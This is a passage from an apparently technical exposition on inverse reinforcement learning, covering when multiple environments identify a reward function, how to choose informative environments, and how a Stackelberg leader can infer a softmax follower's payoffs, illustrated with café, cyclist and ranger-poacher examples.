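Cao and colleagues proved the general result for softmax choosers. Suppose an observer knows the policies of two people who have the same reward function but face different dynamics, or have different discount factors. Write P₁ and γ₁ for the first person's dynamics and discount factor, and P₂ and γ₂ for the second's. The reward is unique up to a constant if the equations

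φ(s) − γ₁·Σ P₁(s′|s,a)·φ(s′) = ψ(s) − γ₂·Σ P₂(s′|s,a)·ψ(s′), for every state s and action a,

have no solutions except those in which φ and ψ are constant. This is the café calculation with more states and the signs reversed.

The condition is awkward to check in this form, because it concerns all possible functions φ and ψ. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, let P₁ᵃ and P₂ᵃ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and put the matrices I − γ₁P₁ᵃ and I − γ₂P₂ᵃ side by side. Then stack the results for all the actions into one tall matrix. With n states, this matrix has 2n columns, one for each unknown value of φ and ψ. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if

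rank of the stacked matrix = 2n − 1.

The rank is the number of columns that are independent of one another. It can't reach 2n, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The condition requires a rank of 2n − 1, which means that the reward is determined except for that constant. In the café example the matrix has four columns and rank 3, so the condition holds.

The condition is fairly easy to meet when actions have varied effects, because there is one equation for every combination of state and action and only two unknowns per state. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all 100 had the required rank of 35. The condition also held for an agent on a 100-square grid that went astray 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

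If two people face the same dynamics and differ only in their known discount factors, the condition reduces to the one under which a single person's choices determine a reward that depends only on the state, as Rolland and colleagues point out. The example of the two cafés meets this condition, but the example of the woman who spends every Friday at a cinema and every Saturday at a restaurant does not. Observing a more patient woman with the same routine therefore wouldn't show how either of them compares cinemas with restaurants.

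### What no number of environments can reveal

New dynamics might not pin down that woman's reward either. Suppose the observer closes some cinemas and makes the buses to others unreliable. She still can't control whether it is Friday or Saturday, so we can add any constant to the reward of every cinema without changing her choices. To learn how she values cinemas relative to restaurants, the observer needs an environment where she can choose between them on the same evening.

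Rolland and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, whatever the person does, as with the weather. If the situation includes such a variable, the observer can't identify the reward, even up to a constant, however many environments they try. For example, a man's choice of café doesn't affect the weather, so it can't reveal whether he likes sunshine.

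This ambiguity is harmless as long as the variable stays beyond the person's control. Rolland and colleagues simulated an agent on a windy grid with 400 states, where the wind changed at random. They never recovered the full reward from environments with different winds, and a fifth environment added nothing to the first four. But an agent trained on the reward they did recover behaved optimally under new winds.

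Rolland and colleagues found something similar in a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two environments gave a rank of 552, well short of the 799 needed to determine the reward. The recovered reward still correctly predicted how the firm would invest if the fluctuations became much larger. When they specified that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), the same two environments determined it exactly.

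Rolland and colleagues also give an exact test for whether data from two environments are enough to predict a softmax chooser's behaviour in a third. The data are enough if every change to the reward that would leave behaviour the same in the first two environments would also leave it the same in the third. So if the chooser's policy in the third environment would add no information about the reward, the observer could already have predicted that policy.

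### Environments that are not different enough

The rank condition either holds or fails, and it assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. When the observer sees only a limited number of choices, how much the environments differ also matters. In the café example, any chance of failure, however small, gives the matrix a rank of 3, but the number of evenings needed to tell the true reward from its rival varies enormously with the size of that chance.

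| Chance that switching succeeds in the second environment | Tries to switch from A (true reward) | Tries to switch from A (rival) | Evenings needed to favour the true reward 20 to 1 | Angle between the environments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 62.2% | 62.2% | No number is enough | 0° |
| 99% | 62.2% | 62.3% | About 1,000,000 | 0.1° |
| 90% | 61.6% | 62.9% | About 9,200 | 1.2° |
| 50% | 58.3% | 66.1% | About 230 | 8.1° |
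| 0% | 50.0% | 73.1% | About 25 | 26.6° |

The most useful change is to make the decision to switch have no effect. A man with the true reward then has no reason to prefer either decision, while a man with the rival reward still enjoys deciding to move to B.

Cao and colleagues noted that estimates are unstable when the equations are close to having extra solutions. In the café example, the observer finds the original gap in value between being in B and being in A by comparing the person's log-odds of choosing B in the two environments. The gap is 6 times the difference in log-odds if switching works half the time, but 398 times the difference if it works 99% of the time, so a tiny error in the log-odds then causes a large error in the estimate.

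The last column of the table uses the second principal angle, a measure proposed by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward changes that cannot be detected from behaviour in an environment form a flat surface in the space of all rewards, like a plane in ordinary space. The surfaces for any two environments share at least one direction, because adding a constant to every reward is undetectable in both. The second principal angle measures how far apart the surfaces are in the next closest direction. It is zero when they share another direction, which is exactly when the rank condition fails.

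Nearly identical dynamics always give a small angle, but dynamics that look very different can too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states, where the agent gets a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In one environment, it lands in the first state 75% of the time, whatever it does. In the other, it lands there 25% of the time, except that one action in the first state makes this slightly more likely. The rank condition holds, but the agent has so little influence over where it goes that its choices hardly depend on which state it prefers. The exact opposite of the true reward therefore explains its behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. An agent trained on that opposite reward does badly in a third environment where actions matter.

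Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a larger angle protects against this. Suppose the observer finds a reward under which both observed policies are within ε of the best possible. Planning with this reward in any other environment then loses at most

ε / (c·sin²(θ/2)),

where θ is the second principal angle and c depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. The guarantee is cautious, since c can be extremely small for softmax choosers who look far ahead, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't show that the losses are ever really that large.

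Their simulations agree with the direction of the result. They recovered rewards from agents on two grids, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. When stronger winds made the two environments more different, the recovered rewards were closer to the true reward and worked better on a grid with a south wind and on one with swapped controls.

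They also prove that a reward recovered from only one environment still works approximately in environments close to it, though it may fail in distant ones. This time closeness depends on the largest principal angle, which has to be small.

### Finding a perfect optimiser's reward by binary search

Making switches unreliable doesn't help if the man is a perfect optimiser. He heads for B whether switching works always or half the time, and the observer still knows only that he likes B at least as much as A. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) gives a similar example with two states and two actions. The transition probabilities differ between two environments, but in both, the second action is always more likely than the first to lead to the second state. The optimal actions are therefore the same in both environments for any reward that depends only on the state.

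Amin and Singh show what an experimenter can learn about a perfectly optimal agent's reward if she can choose any dynamics. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that she sees what the agent would do in every state. She aims to find the reward, scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1.

She first uses a knockout tournament to find the best state. She pairs up the states and builds an environment where the agent can either stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. If it stays in the first state, it likes that state at least as much as the second. All the pairs fit into one environment, so a single experiment eliminates half the candidates. With 8 states, three experiments are enough to find the best one. She finds the worst state in the same way.

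She then uses these two states as the ends of a scale, with the worst worth 0 and the best worth 1. In the next environment, an agent that reaches either state remains there forever. In any other state, it can either stay forever or accept a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and the worst state otherwise. If it accepts, the current state is worth at most p. If it declines, the state is worth at least p.

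Suppose a state is worth 0.3.

| Chance of the best state | Agent's decision | Remaining range for the state's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Accepts | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Declines | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Accepts | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Accepts | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | Declines | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

This is a binary search, like finding a word in a dictionary by repeatedly opening the remaining pages in the middle and discarding the half that can't contain it. The method suits experiments on a perfect optimiser because each decision shows only which option is better, not by how much. If the gamble is set in the middle of the remaining range, either choice halves that range. The experimenter can search for every state's reward in the same series of environments, because each state can have its own gamble.

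Seven rounds narrow every range to less than 0.01. With 8 states, she needs at most 3 + 3 + 7 = 13 experiments, and with 1,000 states at most 10 + 10 + 7 = 27. The number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error she will accept. She doesn't need to know the agent's discount factor, because both options in each choice give rewards over the same future days.

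This result counts environments, not decisions, and with 1,000 states each experiment involves about 1,000 decisions. It also depends on the agent never making a mistake. One wrong choice sends the search into the wrong half of the range, so every later gamble is set in the wrong range too. A softmax chooser would make more mistakes as the search went on, because the two options get closer in value. But a softmax chooser doesn't require a long search, because how often it chooses each option shows how large the difference in value is. This is why two environments can be enough.

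Amin and Singh themselves think it unrealistic that an experimenter could change the environment at will. They expect most experimenters to have a limited set of environments, such as mouse mazes with movable walls, from which they must pick the most informative.

### Changes that add no information

Some changes to the environment don't narrow the set of possible rewards. The simplest is a new starting point. If the observer already knows how the man chooses in both cafés, she learns nothing more by starting him in B instead of A, because his policy is the same. The change only affects how often she sees each part of that policy.

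A new starting point does help if it leads to situations that the person would otherwise never reach.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when the starting point and dynamics are fixed, softmax behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes in situations that never occur. Suppose a traveller always starts in Paris and never gets as far as Rome. Starting her in Rome would reveal her policy there, but it would not remove the ambiguity from potential shaping.

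Adding a known payment without changing the dynamics doesn't remove the shaping either, as the example of paying the man to stay in A showed.

A new layout can also be redundant. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two small grids of white and grey squares, where an optimal agent values the colours the same way on both. The routes available on the first grid narrow down the relative value of the colours more than those on the second. Someone who has seen the optimal routes on the first grid therefore learns nothing more from the second, though the first would still be informative after the second.

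Larian and colleagues also prove that other kinds of feedback don't always make up for a poor environment. If a feature that matters to a person is the same in every course of events an environment allows, even unlimited comparisons between them can't reveal how much she values it, but an environment where the feature varies can.

### What the observer has to assume

The two-environment theorem assumes that the reward stays the same when the dynamics change, that the person understands the new dynamics, and that his behaviour has settled by the time the observer records it. The café example shows what happens when each assumption fails.

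Suppose nobody tells the man that switching has become unreliable, and he goes on choosing B 62.2% of the time. The observer mistakenly thinks he knows, so she looks for a reward that predicts 62.2% in both environments. Only one reward does, up to a constant. It gives him 0.5 more for choosing B than for choosing A, and nothing for being in either café. This is the "trivial" log-probability reward again, and she would wrongly conclude that he doesn't care which café he is in.

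He would probably notice the failed switches after a while. But if half the evenings she records come from before he notices, she will see an average of about 60.3%, and the reward she infers will be about halfway between the true one and the trivial one. She should therefore leave out the first weeks after a change, or tell him about it in advance.

His tastes could also change between the two periods. If he tires slightly of B, so that a day there is worth only 0.7 by the second period, she will infer that staying in B gives him 1.3 more than staying in A. She will think he likes B more than he ever did, because she attributes the whole fall in his choices of B to the new dynamics.

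The data can sometimes expose such errors. Cao and colleagues point out that if no reward fits both policies, at least one assumption is false. In the café example, the only check is that his log-odds of choosing B must change by the same amount in both cafés, and all three mistaken inferences pass it. Situations with more actions provide more checks. The observer could also restore the original arrangement and see whether he returns to choosing B 62.2% of the time. If his tastes had changed, he would choose it only 58.7% of the time.

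Comparing two people avoids the wait but requires them to want the same thing. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person through an environment that changes by itself, as financial markets do, provided that the person adapts. They tested their conditions only on simulated agents and acknowledge that real people don't follow the idealised model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also tested only on simulated agents, but they show that their guarantees still hold for people who are not quite optimal, with an extra error that depends on how far those people fall short.

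## Choosing which environments to test when demonstrations are costly

An experimenter who can set the dynamics freely needs only a few environments to identify a reward. But most experimenters have to choose from the environments they can build, and every demonstration takes somebody's time. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics lab, where moving an object or changing its weight is easy but each demonstration needs a skilled operator, so the lab has to decide which set-ups are worth the operator's time.

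### Ruling out as many rewards as possible

Amin and Singh studied this problem for an agent that optimises perfectly. The observer has a fixed list of environments and keeps track of every reward function that fits the behaviour she has seen so far. She can't know what the agent will do in a new environment, so for each one she works out the minimum number of remaining reward functions she would rule out. She tries the environment with the highest minimum, updates her set, and repeats.

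Suppose 100 candidate rewards remain. In one maze, 50 of them predict that the agent will turn left and 50 that it will turn right, so the observer will rule out 50 whichever way it turns. In another maze, 90 predict left and 10 predict right. She might rule out 90 there, but she is only guaranteed to rule out 10, so she chooses the first maze. In reality there are infinitely many candidates, so Amin and Singh measure the volume they fill instead of counting them.

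This rule is greedy, meaning that it looks only one experiment ahead. It still works well because the experiments have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Earlier experiments can reduce what a given result adds, but never increase it. Suppose the agent's behaviour in a third maze would rule out 30 of the 100 candidates. If the first maze has already ruled out 20 of those, the third rules out only 10 more.

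Suppose the best plan with five experiments rules out a certain volume of rewards. If the observer has ruled out less than that, running those five experiments would make up the whole shortfall, so at least one of them would make up a fifth of it alone. Her greedy choice guarantees at least as much. Each round therefore removes at least a fifth of the remaining shortfall, and 15 rounds remove over 95% of the initial shortfall. In general, if the best plan with n experiments is sure to rule out a volume OPTₙ, greedy selection gets within ε of that volume after n·log(OPTₙ/ε) experiments.

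Amin and Singh tested the rule on a simulated agent in a 10 × 10 grid where the observer could build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They scored each method by its largest error on any square, and the lowest error from a single maze was more than 5. After 25 mazes, greedy selection had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. Greedy selection had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. The random methods seemed to stop improving, perhaps because the mazes they usually produced provided no new information.

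These results came from an approximation, since finding the best maze exactly was impractical. In each round, the observer compared 10 random mazes using 1,000 sampled rewards.

### Looking for costly mistakes

Volume is a crude measure of what the observer still needs to learn, because it includes differences between rewards that would never affect a decision. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis choose environments by how bad the observer's mistakes could be. The observer assigns a probability to each plausible reward and takes the average as her best guess. She then looks for the environment where planning with this guess would lose the most on average, watches the person there, and updates her probabilities.

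For example, an observer wants to plan routes for a cyclist. She knows that a quiet stretch of road is worth 1 more to him than a busy one. She thinks he is equally likely to value a flat stretch 1 more than a hilly one or not to care about hills, so her best guess is that a flat stretch is worth 0.5 more to him.

In one town, he can take a route with three flat stretches or a route with two quiet ones. By her best guess, the routes are worth 1.5 and 2, so she would plan the quiet route. If he doesn't care about hills, her plan is correct. If he does, the flat route is worth 3 and her plan loses 1. Both cases are equally likely, so her expected loss is 0.5. In a town without hills, her expected loss is 0, so she should watch him in the first town. If he makes softmax choices with β = 1 and takes the flat route, the probability that he cares about hills rises from 50% to 86%.

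Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that this rule generally avoids impossible tasks. If every road to the cyclist's destination is closed, all plans are equally bad, so the best guess loses nothing. According to Villin and colleagues, environments chosen this way led to more transferable rewards in the experiments, from fewer demonstrations, than environments chosen at random. However, there is no guarantee of how many demonstrations the method needs. It is also slow, because in each round the observer must solve a planning problem for many combinations of reward and environment.

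### Measuring what an environment can reveal

An observer can also compare environments using Fisher information. Suppose the observer now knows neither of the cyclist's two preferences, both of which are worth 1. On a ride through a city, the cyclist chooses between a quiet street and a busy one at eight junctions, and between a flat road and a hilly one at one junction. On a ride near a village, he makes the first kind of choice at one junction and the second kind at eight. Each choice affects only the next stretch of road.

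With β = 1, he takes the better option 73% of the time at every junction, so each choice gives 0.197 units of information about the preference involved. A city ride gives 1.57 units about quiet streets and 0.197 about flat roads, and a village ride gives the reverse. The observer can watch at most 20 rides.

| Where the 20 rides take place | Standard error for quiet streets | Standard error for flat roads |
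| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 in the city | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 10 in the city and 10 near the village | 0.24 | 0.24 |

To estimate the value of flat roads as precisely from city rides alone, she would need 90 of them.

Villin and colleagues extend this calculation to choices with later consequences. They start from a loss function that measures how badly each candidate reward explains the demonstrations, and use its curvature to measure information. If the loss rises steeply when the observer changes the value of flat roads, only a narrow range of values fits. Changes that behaviour can't reveal, such as potential shaping, don't affect the loss, so its curvature along them is zero. In the cyclist's case, with β = 1, the curvature equals the Fisher information.

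### What more demonstrations in one environment can buy

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how quickly an observer can learn the part of the reward that a single environment reveals. It covers softmax choosers whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as quietness and flatness. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights and the mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour both fall in proportion to 1/n. Earlier bounds fell only in proportion to 1/√n. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore now takes about ten times as many demonstrations, instead of 100 times as many.

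There is little room for further improvement when the dynamics are deterministic, because every method then has a squared error of at least roughly d/n on difficult problems, where d is the number of weights. Researchers don't yet know whether any practical method can reach the best possible rate when the dynamics are random.

The error measure in these results gives no weight to directions with zero curvature. So in a city without hills, the guarantee would cover the value of quiet streets, but the value of flat roads could still be anything.

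*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* instead handles this ambiguity by using a least-squares rule to select one reward from all those that fit, and proves how quickly an estimate of that reward improves with more data. But an observer of the man with the two cafés would arrive at the same reward whether he liked being in B or only liked moving there, however much data she had.

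### Picking the environment with the most left to reveal

For each direction in which the reward could vary, Villin and colleagues divide the information that one more round of demonstrations in an environment would add by the information the observer already has. They define the environment's information gain as the largest of these ratios. The observer then chooses the environment with the largest gain for the next round.

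Suppose she has watched ten city rides, so she has seen 80 choices about traffic and 10 about hills. Another city ride would add a tenth to what she knows about each preference, so its gain is 0.1. A village ride would add 8 choices about hills to the 10 she has seen, a gain of 0.8. She therefore moves to the village and stays for ten rides, until she has seen 90 choices of each kind. She then alternates between the two places.

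The rule is most useful when many of the available environments are alike. Suppose she could choose among nine similar cities and one village. If she visited each in turn, only one ride in ten would be in the village, and she would need about 53 rides to see 90 choices about hills, compared with 20 if she divided her rides equally between the cities and the village.

How much the observer can learn from an environment depends on the reward she is trying to find. If the cyclist avoided traffic 99% of the time, she would learn little from his choices at the city junctions about how strongly he disliked it. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up phase, in which the observer cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. In the active phase that follows, she uses this estimate to calculate the information gains and updates it after each round.

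They prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the loss from planning with the recovered reward is at most roughly

D·d / (number of demonstrations)

in every available environment, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of independent directions of the reward that the available environments can reveal together, which is 2 for the cyclist, and D is a related measure that also allows for randomness in the dynamics. Errors in the reward shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but near the best plan the loss depends on the square of the error, so it falls in proportion to 1/n.

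The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. If the observer visits all the environments in turn and only one of them is informative, the number of environments replaces d in the guarantee. The guarantee for active selection also holds with several demonstrations per visit, up to a limit, which helps when rebuilding an environment is expensive.

In an environment outside the available set, the observer may face a further loss that doesn't shrink with more demonstrations, because none of the available environments reveal some aspects of the reward that matter there. For example, an observer who can only choose among flat cities can't learn to plan routes in the mountains, however well she chooses.

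### Results in simulations

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The observer chose from a set of ten environments, saw 100 demonstrations in total, and then used the recovered reward to plan in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss in any of the new environments, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Ten environments that differ to a similar degree | Ten environments that differ unevenly |
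| --- | --- | --- |
| Active selection from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Visiting each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When the environments differed to a similar degree, active selection chose them about equally often and helped little. It helped more when some were nearly redundant and others unusual. With only one environment, inferring a reward worked less well than copying the behaviour unchanged, so an observer who can't vary the environment may gain nothing from recovering a reward.

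The largest savings came in a second test, with 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid. Three squares were goals with different rewards. Using active selection without a warm-up, the observer needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as she did with 100 when she visited the mazes in turn. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

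The warm-up was unhelpful in practice, although the proof depends on it. In the random environments that differed unevenly, using a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up increased the loss by about 15%, and using all of them roughly tripled the loss. Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may explore well enough by itself, because it starts with environments that reveal something new.

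Active selection often chose mazes where the agent couldn't reach any of the goals. In an open maze like this, a softmax agent moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. An impossible task can therefore be a useful experiment, though a human demonstrator might find it frustrating. The environment-design rule would tend not to select such mazes, because the observer can't make a mistake in them that loses much reward.

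Villin and colleagues also tried choosing every environment in advance, which would suit a lab that can book its operator for only one day. Without any demonstrations, the observer calculates how informative each environment would be as if the person chose at random. This worked fairly well in the random environments, but in the second test it did worse than visiting each maze in turn.

### When the teacher already knows the reward

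Sometimes the person whose goal is being learned also chooses the environments. For example, someone may want to teach a household robot a goal that it can pursue in many different homes. Larian and colleagues study this problem, which they call machine teaching.

The teacher knows the true reward and how a perfect optimiser would behave in every training environment, so she can list in advance every constraint on the reward that the available feedback would reveal. She first chooses environments greedily, each time adding the one that reveals the most constraints not revealed by those already chosen. She then chooses pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

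Larian and colleagues tested this on two families of simulated grids, one of which contained lava. They kept 10 of the 50 layouts in each family for testing. On the test layouts, the robot lost nothing in the plain grids and almost nothing in the lava grids. The losses were larger when they picked the same number of pieces of feedback at random.

The teacher needed fewer environments with demonstrations than with emergency stops, which show only that stopping was better than continuing on a particular route. She used about four plain grids or six lava grids on average with demonstrations, and 12 lava grids with emergency stops. In a separate example with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations also narrowed down the reward the most, because each one implies that the chosen route is at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between routes narrow it down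 further, because demonstrations never show which of two inferior routes is better.

An observer who doesn't know the reward can't plan as efficiently as a teacher who does. In the binary search for a state worth 0.3, the observer needed seven gambles to narrow its value to a range of less than 0.01. A teacher could narrow it that far with two, by showing that the agent declines a 0.296 chance of the best state and accepts a 0.304 chance. The teacher's results suggest how few demonstrations could be enough, but an observer should expect to need more.

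### What the methods assume about the person

Like the binary search, Amin and Singh's greedy selection can't recover from a mistake by the agent, because the mistake may lead the observer to rule out the true reward. Villin and colleagues allow for random mistakes but assume that the observer knows β. If the true β is 10% higher than she thinks, she will infer rewards that are 10% too large. They show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the square of the mismatch, so the limit for a 50% mismatch is 25 times the limit for a 10% mismatch. More demonstrations don't reduce this loss.

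They also assume that the observer knows which features matter. Suppose the cyclist also values scenery, at 0.5, and all the quiet streets in the city are scenic. An observer who leaves out scenery will conclude from city rides that quietness is worth 1.5. The information gain won't reveal the problem, because it measures only what she could learn about the features in her model. Villin and colleagues avoided this in their simulations by giving every combination of state and action its own weight, but that is practical only in small environments.

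Moving people between environments can also invalidate the guarantee for imperfect demonstrators, which requires that a single reward, close to the true one, explain what the person does everywhere. That requirement would fail if the cyclist chose less carefully on unfamiliar village roads than in the city, which he knows well. If his β fell to 0.5 in the village, an observer who watched ten rides in each place would estimate that quiet streets were worth 0.94 and flat roads only 0.55, although he values the two equally.

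She could detect this by comparing the same kind of choice in both places. He picks the quiet street 73% of the time in the city but only 62% of the time near the village. But he passes only ten such junctions on his village rides, too few to show the difference reliably. To check her assumption, she would have to devote more rides to choices about traffic near the village, which the information-gain rule would rate as almost uninformative.

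## Learning another player's payoffs by varying strategies and incentives

In the experiments described so far, an observer changes someone's surroundings and watches the response. But sometimes the observer is part of those surroundings. A shopkeeper sees how customers respond to his prices, and a park ranger sees where a poacher sets his traps once he knows her patrol routes. Both can use their own moves as experiments, although each move also affects their own payoffs.

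Game theorists call this kind of interaction a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower learns what it is and responds. The strategy can be random. For example, the ranger might patrol the north of the park on 60% of days and the south on the others. The poacher then knows the percentages but not where she will be on a given day.

Inverse game theory is the problem of inferring players' payoffs from their behaviour. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) traces the concept to a 2015 paper by Kuleshov and Schrijvers, who showed that computing payoffs from one standard kind of equilibrium is NP-hard unless the game has a special structure. A leader who can choose what to try next is better placed to infer the follower's payoffs, but how much she learns depends on how the follower chooses.

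### What perfect best responses leave out

Suppose the poacher can set traps in the north or the south, or stay at home. His payoffs depend on where the ranger is.

| | Traps in the north | Traps in the south | Stays at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranger in the north | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ranger in the south | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If he is a perfect optimiser, he sets traps in the north as long as she patrols there less than 56% of the time, and in the south otherwise. By trying different percentages, she can find the point where he switches and work out that the north's advantage when she is in the south and the south's advantage when she is in the north are in the ratio 5 to 4. But she can't tell whether they are 0.5 and 0.4 or 0.05 and 0.04.

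She also never sees him stay at home, because one of the two areas is always worth at least 0.47 to him. So she can't learn how close he is to giving up poaching.

Finding the switching points gets harder in larger games, partly because a response may be best only for a small range of the leader's strategies. Wu and colleagues cite work by Letchford and colleagues (2009) and Peng and colleagues (2019) on leaders who learn their best strategy from perfect best responses. In the worst case, the number of responses a leader needs can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

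### Why a noisy follower is easier to learn from

Wu and colleagues show that the leader can learn much more from a softmax follower. In their example, each player has two actions. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower's action 1 | Follower's action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's action 1 | 100 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 1 |
| Leader's action 2 | −99 and 0.9 | 1.1 and 1 |

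The follower always gets 0.1 less from his first action than from his second, so if he optimises perfectly, he never takes the first. The leader then does best with her own second action, which earns her 1.1, and she never learns how small the follower's preference is.

A softmax follower with β = 7.6 takes his first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.76)), or about 32% of the time. The leader's second action now loses her 30.8 on average, while her first action would earn her 32.5. She can also work out the follower's preference from the log-odds of his two actions, as in the café example. The log-odds are 0.76, and dividing by β gives the payoff difference of 0.1.

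The same calculation works for the poacher. With β = 7.6, he responds to the ranger's two simplest strategies as follows.

| | Traps in the north | Traps in the south | Stays at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranger always in the north | 3.8% | 79.0% | 17.3% |
| Ranger always in the south | 93.4% | 2.1% | 4.5% |

When she is always in the north, his log-odds of choosing the south over staying at home are log(79.0/17.3) = 1.52, so the south is worth 0.2 more to him than staying at home. She can work out the other differences in the same way. If she divides her time between the two areas, each difference is a weighted average of the ones she has found, so she can predict his response to any patrol plan.

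Wu and colleagues prove that this works in every game of this kind. If the leader has m actions and sees the exact probabilities of the follower's responses, m strategies are enough to recover all the differences between his payoffs, and in general fewer are not enough. The number of the follower's actions doesn't matter, because his response probabilities for a single strategy show how all of them compare.

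The m strategies must be linearly independent, which means she couldn't produce any of them by combining the others. Patrolling the north 50% of the time and then 60% of the time would meet this condition, but the ranger would have to extrapolate a long way from two similar strategies. If each measured difference were wrong by 0.01, her estimates for the two pure strategies could be wrong by 0.09 and 0.11. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that the leader try each of her actions in turn, a method they call PURE.

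She can't learn whether the poacher would rather have her in the north or the south, whichever strategies she uses. He can't influence where she goes, so his choices don't reveal this preference, just as a man's choice of café couldn't show whether he liked sunshine. She doesn't need to know the preference to plan her patrols, because it doesn't affect his responses.

### How many responses the leader needs

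In practice, the ranger sees one response at a time and has to estimate the probabilities. Wu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the number of responses she needs is

m·log(mn/δ) / (ρ·ε²).

Here n is the number of actions the follower can take, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability with which he takes any of them. With this many responses, the average error in his payoffs, leaving out the hidden constants, is at most about ε/β with probability 1 − δ.

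The rarest action matters because the leader needs to know its probability to within a certain percentage. The poacher's rarest response is setting traps in the south when the ranger is there, which he does 2.1% of the time. To estimate this probability to within about 10%, the ranger has to see this response about 100 times, which takes about 4,800 days in the south. A 10% error in a probability changes its logarithm by about 0.1, so the error in the payoff is about 0.1/7.6 = 0.013.

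More noise is not always better for the leader, although Wu and colleagues describe bounded rationality as a blessing for her. For two actions that differ in value by d, the Fisher information β²p(1 − p) is largest when β is about 2.4/d, which is about 24 when d is 0.1 and about 4.8 when d is 0.5. With a much lower β, the follower chooses almost at random, and with a much higher one, he almost never takes the worse action. At β = 16, for example, the poacher would set traps in the ranger's area only about once in 3,000 days when she was always in the south.

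For followers who are nearly perfect optimisers, Wu and colleagues propose a variant called PURE-Exp. If the follower almost always responds the same way to one of the leader's actions, she replaces that action with an equal mixture of it and a randomly chosen strategy, and starts counting responses again. The new strategy may bring the follower closer to a tie between responses.

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on randomly generated games, usually with 10 actions for each player. PURE gave smaller errors than dividing the same number of responses among 100, 1,000 or 10,000 random strategies, especially when β was low. PURE-Exp did better than PURE for more rational followers, but it also got worse as β rose further. All the followers were simulated. Wu and colleagues couldn't get access to existing data on people in security games, which would have been too small anyway. Their tests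 of how error depends on game size used 10 million responses per game.

They also show when approximate payoffs are good enough for planning against a perfect optimiser. The leader takes the strategy that looks best and mixes in a little of another, chosen so that the response she wants is clearly the follower's best. Small errors in her estimates then don't change his response. But the guarantee holds only if she can make each of his actions his best response by a clear margin, so it doesn't cover games with dominated actions, such as the game Wu and colleagues use to motivate their approach.

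### What happens if β is wrong

The leader needs to know β to turn log-odds into payoffs. Wu and colleagues assume it is known and use 7.6, an estimate from experiments with people, for payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. Other experiments they cite give estimates from 4 to 16.

Suppose the leader assumes that β is 7.6, and the payoffs of the follower's two actions differ by 0.1. If his true β is 4, she will infer a difference of 0.05, and if it is 16, she will infer 0.21. As in the café example, she will still predict his behaviour correctly as long as his β stays the same.

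### Learning faster with a known structure

A leader who already knows something about the form of the payoffs can get by with fewer strategies. In a security game, a defender divides her protection among several targets and an attacker chooses one of them. The standard model assumes that the value of attacking target j is

wⱼ·xⱼ + bⱼ,

where xⱼ is the probability that the defender protects it, bⱼ is its value when unprotected and wⱼ is the effect of protection. According to Wu and colleagues, Haghtalab and colleagues proved in 2016 that three suitable strategies are enough to recover these numbers, however many targets there are.

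Two strategies are too few because they give fewer log-odds than there are unknowns. With 20 targets there are 40 unknowns, or 39 if we leave out a constant added to all the values. Each strategy gives 19 log-odds, so two give 38 and three give 57. In a general game with 20 leader actions, the leader would need 20 strategies. Needing only three here depends on the assumption that protecting one target doesn't affect the value of attacking another, which would be false if a poacher also avoided areas next to a patrol.

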